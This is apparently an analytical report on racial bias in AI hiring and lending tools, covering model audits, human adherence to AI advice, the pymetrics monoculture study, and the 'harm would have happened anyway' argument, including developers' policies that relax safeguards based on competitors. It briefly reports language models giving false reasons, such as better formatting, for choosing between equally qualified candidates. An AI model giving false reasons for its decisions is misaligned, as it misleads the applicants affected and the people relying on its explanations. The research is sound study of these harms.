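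The size of the effect depended on the model. Across Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods in five states, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-neighbourhood version an average of 12.0 percentage points more often than the White-neighbourhood version. Its largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a Llama model adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

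The researchers also tried adding three anti-bias instructions to the prompt, but none narrowed the gap for all four models. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's slightly. Telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap for both Llama models and for Mistral. Telling it to make fair decisions that complied with the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

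The reasons the models gave for refusals also differed between neighbourhoods. Mistral refused both versions at nearly the same rate, but it cited "Other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods. That reason is too vague for an applicant to fix the problem or dispute the refusal. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information.

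Earlier lending audits stated the applicant's race outright. In one, described by Agarwal and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues varied race and credit score in 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real records. They found racial disparities in the decisions of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced.

### Why the hiring and lending audits disagree

The lending audit used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, smaller and older than most of those in the hiring audit, but age and size can't fully explain why the results differed. Both audits included Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names more than any other model in hiring and had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in lending.

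One possible explanation is how each audit signalled race. A name only hints at race, and developers may have trained models not to react to it. The lending prompt gave the minority share of the neighbourhood as a number, next to figures about the loan. A model trained on text about property values and defaults could treat that number as information about risk, much as lenders did under redlining. Fair lending rules bar mortgage software from using this kind of proxy, so the audit shows what might happen if a lender gave the data to a language model without thinking about it.

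The lending prompt also left out credit score, savings and length of employment, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information. Real lenders had refused these applications, so many were probably borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision. The researchers also did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular.

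The task may also matter. The GPT-4 Turbo audit found racial disparities in lending without any neighbourhood data, which suggests that the signal is not the whole explanation. Researchers could test the effect of the task by putting names on mortgage applications and neighbourhoods on resumes, and using the same models for both.

### What an audit leaves out

An audit compares two applicants who face the same model, so it does not measure how much the model adds to existing harm. To measure that, researchers also need to know how biased the people it replaces or advises were without it, and how closely the people it advises follow its recommendations.

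In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices in an online experiment with 528 people in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants completed one round without AI and three with recommendations they believed came from an AI, but which the researchers had set to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

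Participants had to choose three people, so those who chose only qualified candidates had to favour one race. The table shows how often they chose more White than non-White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured White candidates | Share of choices that favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
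| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately pro-minority | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely pro-minority | 0% | 9.3% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. When they saw biased AI recommendations, their choices shifted to match them almost completely, whichever racial group the recommendations favored. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were affected.

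The 90% figure overstates adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow, because about half of the participants would have favoured White candidates anyway. Suppose a share *a* of them do whatever the AI recommends, and the rest choose as they would have without it. Then 0.904 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.493, which gives *a* = 0.81. The severely pro-minority recommendations give the same figure. For low-status jobs, the calculation gives 0.67 and 0.74. Under moderate bias, it gives values from about 0.8 to slightly over 1, so people may follow a biased recommendation more readily when the bias is harder to notice.

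Real recruiters might follow AI less or more than the participants, who were members of the public with nothing at stake, most of them with little or no hiring experience. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the 15% of rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate. The AI never recommended that candidate, so this removed cases where people went against its advice and probably raises the estimate of how often people follow it.

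### An illustration with a human baseline

If people follow the AI in a share a of cases and otherwise decide as they would have without it, the gap in the final decisions is a weighted average:

final gap = a × AI gap + (1 − a) × human gap

Subtracting the human gap gives the change that the AI makes:

change = a × (AI gap − human gap)

This illustration combines results from two studies with an assumed adherence of 0.9, not data from an employer. The human gap is 2.1 points, from Kline and colleagues, and the AI gap is −0.6 points, close to GPT-4o-mini's. The final gap is 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 2.1, or −0.33 points, a change of −2.43 points from the human gap. The table shows the same calculation for two other models and for a lower adherence.

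| AI gap (points) | Final gap, adherence 0.9 | Change, adherence 0.9 | Final gap, adherence 0.5 | Change, adherence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.1 (like GPT-3.5) | +2.10 | 0 | +2.10 | 0 |
| −0.6 (like GPT-4o-mini) | −0.33 | −2.43 | +0.75 | −1.35 |
| −3.0 (like Llama-3.1-8B) | −2.49 | −4.59 | −0.45 | −2.55 |

A model like GPT-3.5 fails the audit but leaves the gap between Black and White applicants unchanged, because it is as biased as the people it advises. A model like GPT-4o-mini also fails, but nearly closes the gap. When people follow Llama-3.1-8B's advice closely, the gap reverses to disadvantage White applicants and is slightly larger than the gap people produced on their own. All three models would create a gap at an employer that did not previously discriminate.

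The lending audit can't provide the AI figure for a similar calculation because Agarwal and colleagues varied only the neighbourhood. Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 2 points in human mortgage decisions, but that gap concerns the applicant's own race.

The formula assumes that people who override the AI decide as they would have without it. This may be wrong, because a recruiter who rejects a recommendation has still seen it, and may also try to balance the shortlist afterwards. The formula also assumes that overrides are equally common for every kind of applicant and recommendation. Suppose the AI recommends 48.0% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants, and recruiters follow every recommendation except that they reject one in twenty of the Black applicants it recommends. They follow almost 99% of all recommendations, and the formula predicts a gap of about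 −0.6 percentage points. But the Black rate falls to 46.2%, so the actual gap is +1.8 points, which shows that a few overrides can restore most of the original discrimination.

The formula also needs an adherence figure that excludes agreement that would have happened anyway, which was most of the agreement in the Dane County bail trial. Using that trial's raw agreement rate of 75.5% as adherence gives a change of −2.0 points in the illustration. The method used above for the online experiment gives an adherence of about 19% and a change of −0.5 points.

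### Deployed products and imperfect signals

The hiring models employers buy usually rank candidates rather than answer yes or no about each one. Many turn the resume and the job description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank candidates by how similar their numbers are to the job's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for such systems. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in the results. In the paper's example, demographic changes to a resume had little effect on scores or shortlists, but some measures of ranking gave borderline results, including one for the version with no demographic signal.

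Measured bias can differ greatly between models that rank resumes and models that answer questions about them. University of Washington researchers found in 2024 that three language models ranking resumes by similarity favoured White-associated names 85% of the time. When Wilson and colleagues used the same procedure to set the moderate bias in their experiment, White men made up about 83% of the resumes selected in comparisons with Black men. A product built on embeddings may therefore not favour Black names, even though some newer chat models do in a yes-or-no test. GPT-3.5 also accepted 91% of candidates, which is far from how an employer would use a screener, and the gap might be quite different if it could pick only 10%. Decision records from real products, such as the pymetrics data behind Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), avoid this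 problem but have no matched pairs.

The rules of a test can also make a decision-maker look biased when it is not. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a final section on community activities and interests. These sections suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, some more openly than others. When nine open models had to choose one of two resumes, one group's selection rate was only 0.39 times the Anglo rate. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of adverse impact, a selection rate substantially lower than that of the most selected group. But the models mostly chose whichever resume came first, and they preferred resumes with the extra section to those without. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared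 a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is right if the aim is to learn how a model rates the groups. But a product that forces a choice would turn the same quirks into real rejections, because an employer with ten interview slots cannot accept ties. An audit should therefore use the same decision rule as the product.

Names are also an imperfect signal. They may suggest social class as well as race, although Kline and colleagues found no clear sign that employers responded differently to individual first names within the same race and sex. Because the lists of names come from published studies, a language model may have learned in training to respond more cautiously to those names than to others.

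Swapping only the name also misses bias triggered by other parts of the resume. Chen and Xiao found that models could identify the intended background in about 76% of cases from the activities section alone, without a name, nationality or any difference in languages. With the weakest hints, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. But recognising a background did not noticeably change the models' scores, which differed on average by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo versions.

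### Even-handed but wrong

Most audits of language models test fairness between groups but not validity, which is the ability to choose the better candidate. These are separate properties. A program that tossed a coin for every applicant would pass a name-swap audit but reject about half of the best candidates.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models on pairs of resumes in which one was designed to be better. They started with 186 real job descriptions and had language models write a resume that met each job's requirements. They then made a second version by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. The model under test could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

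When the resumes differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one about 90% of the time, GPT-5 about 87% and GPT-4o-mini about 55%. Most models did better when the difference was larger. In most of their errors, the models declined to choose, which is less harmful if a person then looks at the file, but Llama-3.1-8B chose the worse candidate in about two thirds of its errors.

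Castleman and colleagues also had models compare equally qualified candidates from different groups. Many models picked one instead of declining to choose, sometimes giving a false reason such as better formatting. When they had to choose, several models favoured women and Black candidates, as models did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, while GPT-5's choices were close to even.

Language models wrote the test resumes, and real candidates seldom differ by a neat list of qualifications. On anonymised real resumes, the models chose correctly about 9 percentage points less often, so the main results are probably optimistic. Castleman and colleagues did not use human judgments as the standard, because recruiters also make mistakes and show bias. That makes sense for testing whether a model is right, but the test cannot show whether an employer who switched to the model would reject more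 good candidates than before. Recruiters would have to judge the same pairs to show that.

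## Records of deployed hiring software and repeated rejection

Audit studies use invented applicants, so they cannot show what hiring software did to real ones. The companies that sell the software have that information but rarely share it. One exception is pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information but could not veto their findings.

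An algorithmic monoculture is a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues looked for two harms it might cause. The software might recommend far fewer people of one race for a job, and it might reject the same people wherever they applied.

### From a game to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, 12 of which are the same for every position. The model that scores them receives only data on how they played, not their names, resumes or race.

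*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), by pymetrics staff and outside auditors, describes how the company trains these models. The employer chooses 50 to 100 of its best performers in the job, and they play the same games. The model learns to distinguish their results from those of a sample of people in pymetrics' database. A high score means an applicant plays like the employer's best current staff.

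The software scores each application from 0 to 1 and recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, which is reasonable because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. But the records do not include the employers' final decisions.

### The four-fifths test

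US regulators test for adverse impact by comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ most selected group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues calculate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

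Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the test for adverse impact. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers reached the same conclusion. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. By that measure, the software had adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%) and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32%).

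Pooling positions can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of ten positions. The software recommends 54 Black and 58 White applicants for each of nine positions, and 40 Black and 58 White applicants for the tenth. The pooled rates are 52.6% and 58%, a ratio of 0.91. For the tenth position, the ratio is 0.69 and z is 2.55, so it fails the test. With only 50 applicants from each group and the same rates, z would be 1.80 and the position would pass, so the test misses disparities in many small positions.

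To illustrate the problem, Stanford HAI uses the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Cancelling does not seem to have been the main reason here, because only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, which left few strong gaps in favour of other groups to offset the rest. It seems more likely that wide gaps in some positions were diluted by narrow gaps in many others.

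The 10.62% figure is already corrected for the chance failures expected across several hundred tests. Without that correction, 136 positions (17.6%) fail for Black applicants. Missing data probably lower the figure too, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and many positions had too few who did. However, the records come from many countries, and London is the most common city, so US law would not apply to some of the positions that fail.

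Positions that fail the test received 25.87% of the applications from Black applicants, though not all of these would have succeeded with fairer software. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications, or 7.45% of all those they submitted. For Asian applicants, the same change would have added 29,320 recommendations, or 3.75% of their applications.

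### Why models that passed a test failed later

pymetrics says that it tests every model before use and discards any that fails the four-fifths test. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked the company's code and found that it did carry out these tests. pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its staff are among the authors, but the later findings don't necessarily contradict it.

The test before use relies on more than 10,000 people from pymetrics' database, with equal numbers from each racial group, but the applicants for a particular job may be very different. For example, if the Black people in the database work in many industries but those applying to a bank are mostly recent graduates, a model can pass the test on the database and fail it on the bank's applicants. pymetrics also said that it retested models on real applicants, which should have revealed such failures. Lichtenberg (2026)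 reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

The records do not show what caused the gaps either. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the research team, Sarah Bana guesses that some habits of play stand in for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may have good reason to be more cautious. Bana also suspects that the models were trained on the play of employees who were not very diverse.

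### A disparity without a baseline

This part of the study doesn't compare the software with human decisions, so it shows that applicants of some races did worse under the software, but not whether they would have done better without it. The estimate of 11,513 lost recommendations compares the software with a version of itself that selects every group at the same rate, rather than with an employer that doesn't use the software.

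Such an employer would still have had to reject most of its applicants by some method, which could have produced a wider or narrower racial gap. In Stanford HAI's summary, the researchers nevertheless write that the tools "increase racial bias". Bana is more careful in the interview, saying, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

Bommasani and colleagues mention the Fortune 500 study described earlier, in which 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That 7% can't be subtracted from 10.62% as a baseline, because the study compared applicants who were alike, while the four-fifths test compares everyone who applied, including people with different skills. Failing the test also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the games predict job performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether they do.

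Employers could find out whether the software rejects good candidates by letting a random sample of applicants past it, as Bana advises. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a similar approach for lenders.

### Rejected for all ten positions

Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the software does not recommend a person for any position they applied for. This happened to 10% of the 35,712 people who applied for four positions (about 3,600) and 4% of the 522 who applied for ten (about 21), so the 10% figure is much firmer evidence. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

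If each decision were independent and had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.016%, which is less than one person in the group of 522.

However, this calculation exaggerates the difference because it treats all positions as equally selective. Suppose a tenth of the people who make ten applications choose positions that reject 70% of applicants, and everyone else chooses positions that reject 38.7%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but the expected share of people with ten rejections rises to about 0.29%, 18 times as high as it would be if every position rejected 41.8%.

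The researchers' own baseline deals with this problem. For each person, they multiply together the rejection rates of the positions that person applied for, then average the results over everyone who made the same number of applications. For ten applications, this in effect estimates how often ten different people, one for each position, would all have been rejected. The observed rate of rejection from every position was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

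The software could cause some of this excess directly. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score twice, though few people did. More often, the models differed but used the same stored results, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game data for 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired or had a poor connection could carry that result into every pymetrics application during that time.

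Some of the ten positions may have been at the same company, so the count doesn't show how many people the software shut out of ten different employers.

### How many applications would be enough?

Because the software gives the same result whenever it gets the same data, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied more widely. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939 people. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, so nobody would have been rejected by all 495.

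Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers also tried a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one other applicant with a model that had actually assessed that person. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. People needed 25 applications to bring the average chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

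The figure of 25 is an average and would not be enough for everyone. If only 52 of the 495 models recommended a person, there is about a 6% chance that none of 25 models drawn at random would recommend them. A recommendation also gets an applicant only as far as a human recruiter.

### Fictitious applicants as a human comparison

Bommasani and colleagues used data from the Fortune 500 study to see whether repeated rejection also happens without a shared vendor. Among applicants with four applications, the baseline predicted that 33.3% would hear from nobody, and the actual figure was 28.9%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between the predicted and actual figures were small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised software.

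The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the applicants in the earlier study were fictitious. Its researchers never sent one person's resume to many employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to construct "applicants" afterwards by grouping resumes that matched on first name, race, sex, age group and a few other details, such as club membership. Work history could differ within a group, and the original design made all the resumes about equally appealing.

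Real applicants differ in ways that any employer might notice. One person always writes careless applications, and another has the experience that most firms want. If ten recruiters who have never met all reject the careless applicant, their decisions are correlated without any shared software. The fictitious applicants had no such lasting strengths or weaknesses, so recruiters' decisions about them would have looked independent even if all recruiters had identical tastes.

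A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. If recruiters decide separately, and each rejects the weakest tenth of applicants 91% of the time and everyone else 36.3% of the time, the average rejection rate is again 41.8%.

| Positions applied for | Rejected for all of them, pymetrics data | Independent draws at 41.8% | Separate recruiters, with a weak tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.1% | 8.4% |
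| 10 | 4% | 0.016% | 3.9% |

The invented rates were chosen to fit the data, so they are not evidence that recruiters behave this way. They do show that separate recruiters could produce about as much repeated rejection as the software did. The researchers' baseline allows for differences between positions but not between applicants, so the repeated rejection above that baseline combines the effect of shared software with agreement about applicants that would exist without it.

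How much of the excess repeated rejection comes from the software depends on what the pymetrics games measure. If they capture abilities that recruiters also notice, much of the excess would have occurred without pymetrics. If they mostly capture noise, such as an unlucky session, the excess comes from the software, because recruiters would not have agreed about that noise. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need recruiters at several firms, or several unrelated vendors, to assess the same real applicants.

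### Is it worse if every employer uses the same software?

Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, argues elsewhere that people shut out everywhere by a shared system could reasonably object to it if an easy alternative would exclude fewer people. As an alternative, she favors having each firm add some randomness to its screening.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that what matters is who gets a job, and that passing the first screen is usually worth little to someone who is then turned down. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all.

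They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. With a shared ranking, a given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible orders, or one third. If each firm has its own ranking, the same candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one third.

A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole racial group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can exclude people in other ways. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second may never get a job if each firm's first choice is a different person. Which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is certain to exclude the group it ranks last, while separate ones may not exclude any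 group entirely.

The argument about fixed numbers is strong, and it applies to the pymetrics findings. If employers would have filled the same jobs anyway, repeated rejection mostly moves harm from some applicants to about as many others. The rejected applicants could also apply to the many employers that did not use pymetrics.

But how long each person is out of work also matters. Ten people who are each out of work for a month usually suffer less than one person who is out of work for ten months, because savings run out and employers become warier of long gaps. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would keep rejecting the same people, because any decent one would respond to new credentials and recent performance at work. The pymetrics models did not have this information. They used the same game results for 330 days, so an applicant who earned a qualification during that time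 would have got the same score. Hedden and Raghavan's example of the runner-up also assumes that firms work down a ranked list. A firm that discards everyone who scores below 0.5 may never reach applicants who scored poorly on the shared model.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that made separate, equally accurate estimates of each candidate hired better people overall than firms that shared one estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan also find that firms relying on one algorithm learn less about candidates it has underrated, because no firm hires them and sees how they perform.

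Separate judgments have less of an advantage when they share the same mistakes, as human ones often do. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A shared system could gain the advantages of separate judgments by averaging many of them, but they doubt this is practical because someone would still have to collect all the separate opinions. The pymetrics models are far from doing this, because they all rely on the same few games.

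These models assume an idealised market in which everyone applies to every firm at once. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments in which employers move towards or away from a shared algorithm. The pymetrics records could be a starting point if researchers could link them to employment records. Researchers could then compare how long the people pymetrics rejected everywhere stayed out of work with how long similar people did after applying to employers that screened in other ways.

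## The argument that the harm would have happened anyway

A common defence of AI systems is the substitution argument, which holds that some or all of a harm would have happened another way if the organisation had not used the system. Hedden and Raghavan make a version of it when they claim that the same number of people go without a job whichever algorithm firms use. People who make this argument often conflate three different claims.

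Suppose a lender's software charges a nurse 18% interest on a car loan when her record justifies 10%. The lender may say its loan officers would also have charged her 18%. The company that sold the software may say the lender would otherwise have bought a rival product with the same flaw. Either may say that without this offer she would have borrowed from a high-cost lender at 40%. These claims need different evidence, because the first is about how loan officers decide, the second is about the market for software, and the third is about what the nurse would have done next.

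### If a person would have made the same decision

The substitution rate, s, is the share of the harm traced to a tool that the same people would have suffered anyway. H is the harm traced to the tool, and E is the harm from extra decisions that the organisation makes only because the tool makes them cheap:

added harm = H × (1 − s) + E

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1,000 loan applicants in a year, and loan officers would have wrongly refused 800 of the same people. The substitution rate is 0.8, so the software adds 200 wrongful refusals.

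The second term matters because organisations tend to make more decisions when each one costs less. According to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, organisations adopt algorithms to handle more cases than people can, and success in one setting becomes a reason to use them in others. Credit scores, for example, now affect decisions well outside lending. Suppose the lender would never have paid officers to review its existing customers, but the software reviews 50,000 of them a year and wrongly cuts the credit limits of 1%. That harms another 500 people and raises the added harm from 200 to 700.

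An extra decision adds harm, and so belongs in E, only when the person would have been better off with no decision. A driver, for example, is usually better off if nobody considers stopping the car. But if lending software considers applicants whom the loan officers would have had no time for, those it wrongly refuses would not have had a loan anyway.

The formula also counts the people newly harmed but leaves out those newly spared. If the software approves 300 people whom the officers would have wrongly refused, its marginal contribution is 700 − 300, or 400. For loan applicants alone, it is 200 − 300, or −100. We therefore cannot tell from a substitution rate of 80% whether the software made things better or worse.

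To estimate the rate, researchers need the human decision and the software's output on the same files. Two studies described earlier have both. In the Freddie Mac comparison, the 1995 software marked 55.2% of files for caution, and the human underwriters had marked half of those. In Dane County, the bail formula would have required cash bail in 344 of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and the judge required cash bail in 149 of those 344, or 43%. Dividing the human total by the software's total would have given much higher rates, 88% and 69%, because the totals don't show how often the two disagreed about individuals.

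These figures cover all unfavourable decisions, and the rate for mistaken ones could be higher or lower. They also describe software deciding alone. When a person makes the final decision, the harm attributed to the tool has to exclude cases in which that person would have ignored its output.

A high substitution rate also weakens the case for buying the tool. If the software refuses the same people the loan officers would have refused, its decisions about them are no better, and the lender gains only speed and lower costs. The West Springfield police gave this reason for dropping PredPol.

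### Which alternative should count

Comparing software with the people it replaces is a reasonable starting point, since an imperfect tool can still improve on their decisions. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges who used risk assessments would have produced smaller racial disparities than judges deciding alone. The report also notes that human decisions are subject to the same theorems as algorithms, which show that several attractive measures of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. A tool that fails one of these measures may still come closer to meeting it than the people it replaces.

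Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein add in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an investigator can rerun an algorithm with different inputs to see what changes its answer, while a loan officer may not know, or may not admit, why they refused someone. This works only if the lender keeps the model and its data and lets investigators use them.

In some work, people's decisions are the only available standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses the evaluation of tenders, where nobody knows for certain which bid deserves to win. It describes a test that compared a human evaluator working with AI to two human evaluators. Across 200 invented cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI, which the paper interprets as no worse and slightly better. A gap that small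 on 200 cases is hard to tell from no gap. Two evaluators who share a prejudice will also be consistent with each other, so a tool that matches them can pass the test while repeating their prejudice.

Current practice is also a weak standard when people are complaining about it. The table continues the invented example and compares the software's 1,000 wrongful refusals with the number under each of four ways of deciding the same applications.

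| Alternative | Wrongful refusals | Software's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers as they work now | 1,100 | −100 |
| A short published rule on income and debt | 950 | +50 |
| Loan officers who help applicants complete their files | 900 | +100 |
| No prediction: approve everyone who meets the legal minimum | 0 | +1,000 |

The last row leaves out the costs of approving everyone, such as lenders' losses and debts that borrowers cannot repay. But the two middle rows show how software can beat current practice and still be worse than a modest reform. In the Philippine interview trial, for instance, separating the interviewer from the judge might have produced part of the gain without AI.

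In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that using machine learning to predict what individuals will do, and making decisions about them based on those predictions, has recurring flaws. For example, accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the people affected often have no practical way to contest the decisions. They say the developer has to show that the practice is legitimate, and that pointing to biased humans isn't enough.

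Defenders of the human baseline can reply that critics can make any tool look harmful if they are free to invent the alternative. They are right that, if the lender would never have trained its officers to help with paperwork, a comparison with better-trained officers does not show what would have happened without the software. The comparison with current practice estimates what the software changed, while the comparison with a reformed procedure shows what the lender could have achieved instead. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to judge increases in risk against "appropriate base cases", and much of the disagreement is over which cases are appropriate.

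The human baseline can also change. Without underwriting software, calls in the 1990s for fairer mortgage decisions might have led lenders to supervise loan officers more closely. Loan officers' decisions in 1993 are therefore probably too low a standard for judging software used ten years later.

### If another company would have supplied the same tool

Vendors claim instead that their customers would have bought a similar product elsewhere. Records of rival bids, and of what customers bought after cancelling a contract, would show how often this is true. But a rival's product harms the same people only if it makes the same mistakes, so researchers would also have to run both products on the same applicants.

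Some developers of the most advanced AI models use this argument in their safety policies. These policies deal with catastrophic harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, rather than discrimination, but they are the clearest statements of the reasoning. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such policies judged risk partly against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

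| Company | How its policy took other models into account |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Might adjust security if its model could do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
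| Meta (February 2025) | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Considered what a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to another developer's actions. The company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

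The argument has some merit. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, a second company's refusal may prevent very little. Safeguards also take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind, although this concern does not appear in any of the policies.

In practice a company would struggle to show that the argument applies, because it would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that in May 2025 Anthropic could not yet say whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and companies keep some of their safeguards secret. The substitution rate also depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions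 questionable and the last unlikely.

For harms that grow with the number of users, the argument mostly fails. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. The careless one gives dangerous health advice to 1 user in 10,000, and the careful one to 1 in 100,000, so together they endanger 1,100 people. If the company behind the careful one weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises to 2,000. The 900 extra people were using the careful chatbot, so the careless one would not have endangered them.

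The same reasoning applies to bias in hiring and lending tools. A vendor that stops testing for bias because a rival never tested exposes its own customers' applicants to a new harm. The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is stronger when a vendor is considering withdrawing its product, because its customers may then move to the rival.

Meta's test also has a problem when two companies each release a model that would enable the same attack. The attack would still occur if only one company held back, so neither model is critical under Meta's definition, even though the attack could not happen if both held back. Companies can also reason this way about models that nobody has released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

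Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such clauses tie a company's standards to industry practice rather than the absolute level of risk. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find similar reasoning in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but that research is strictly regulated.

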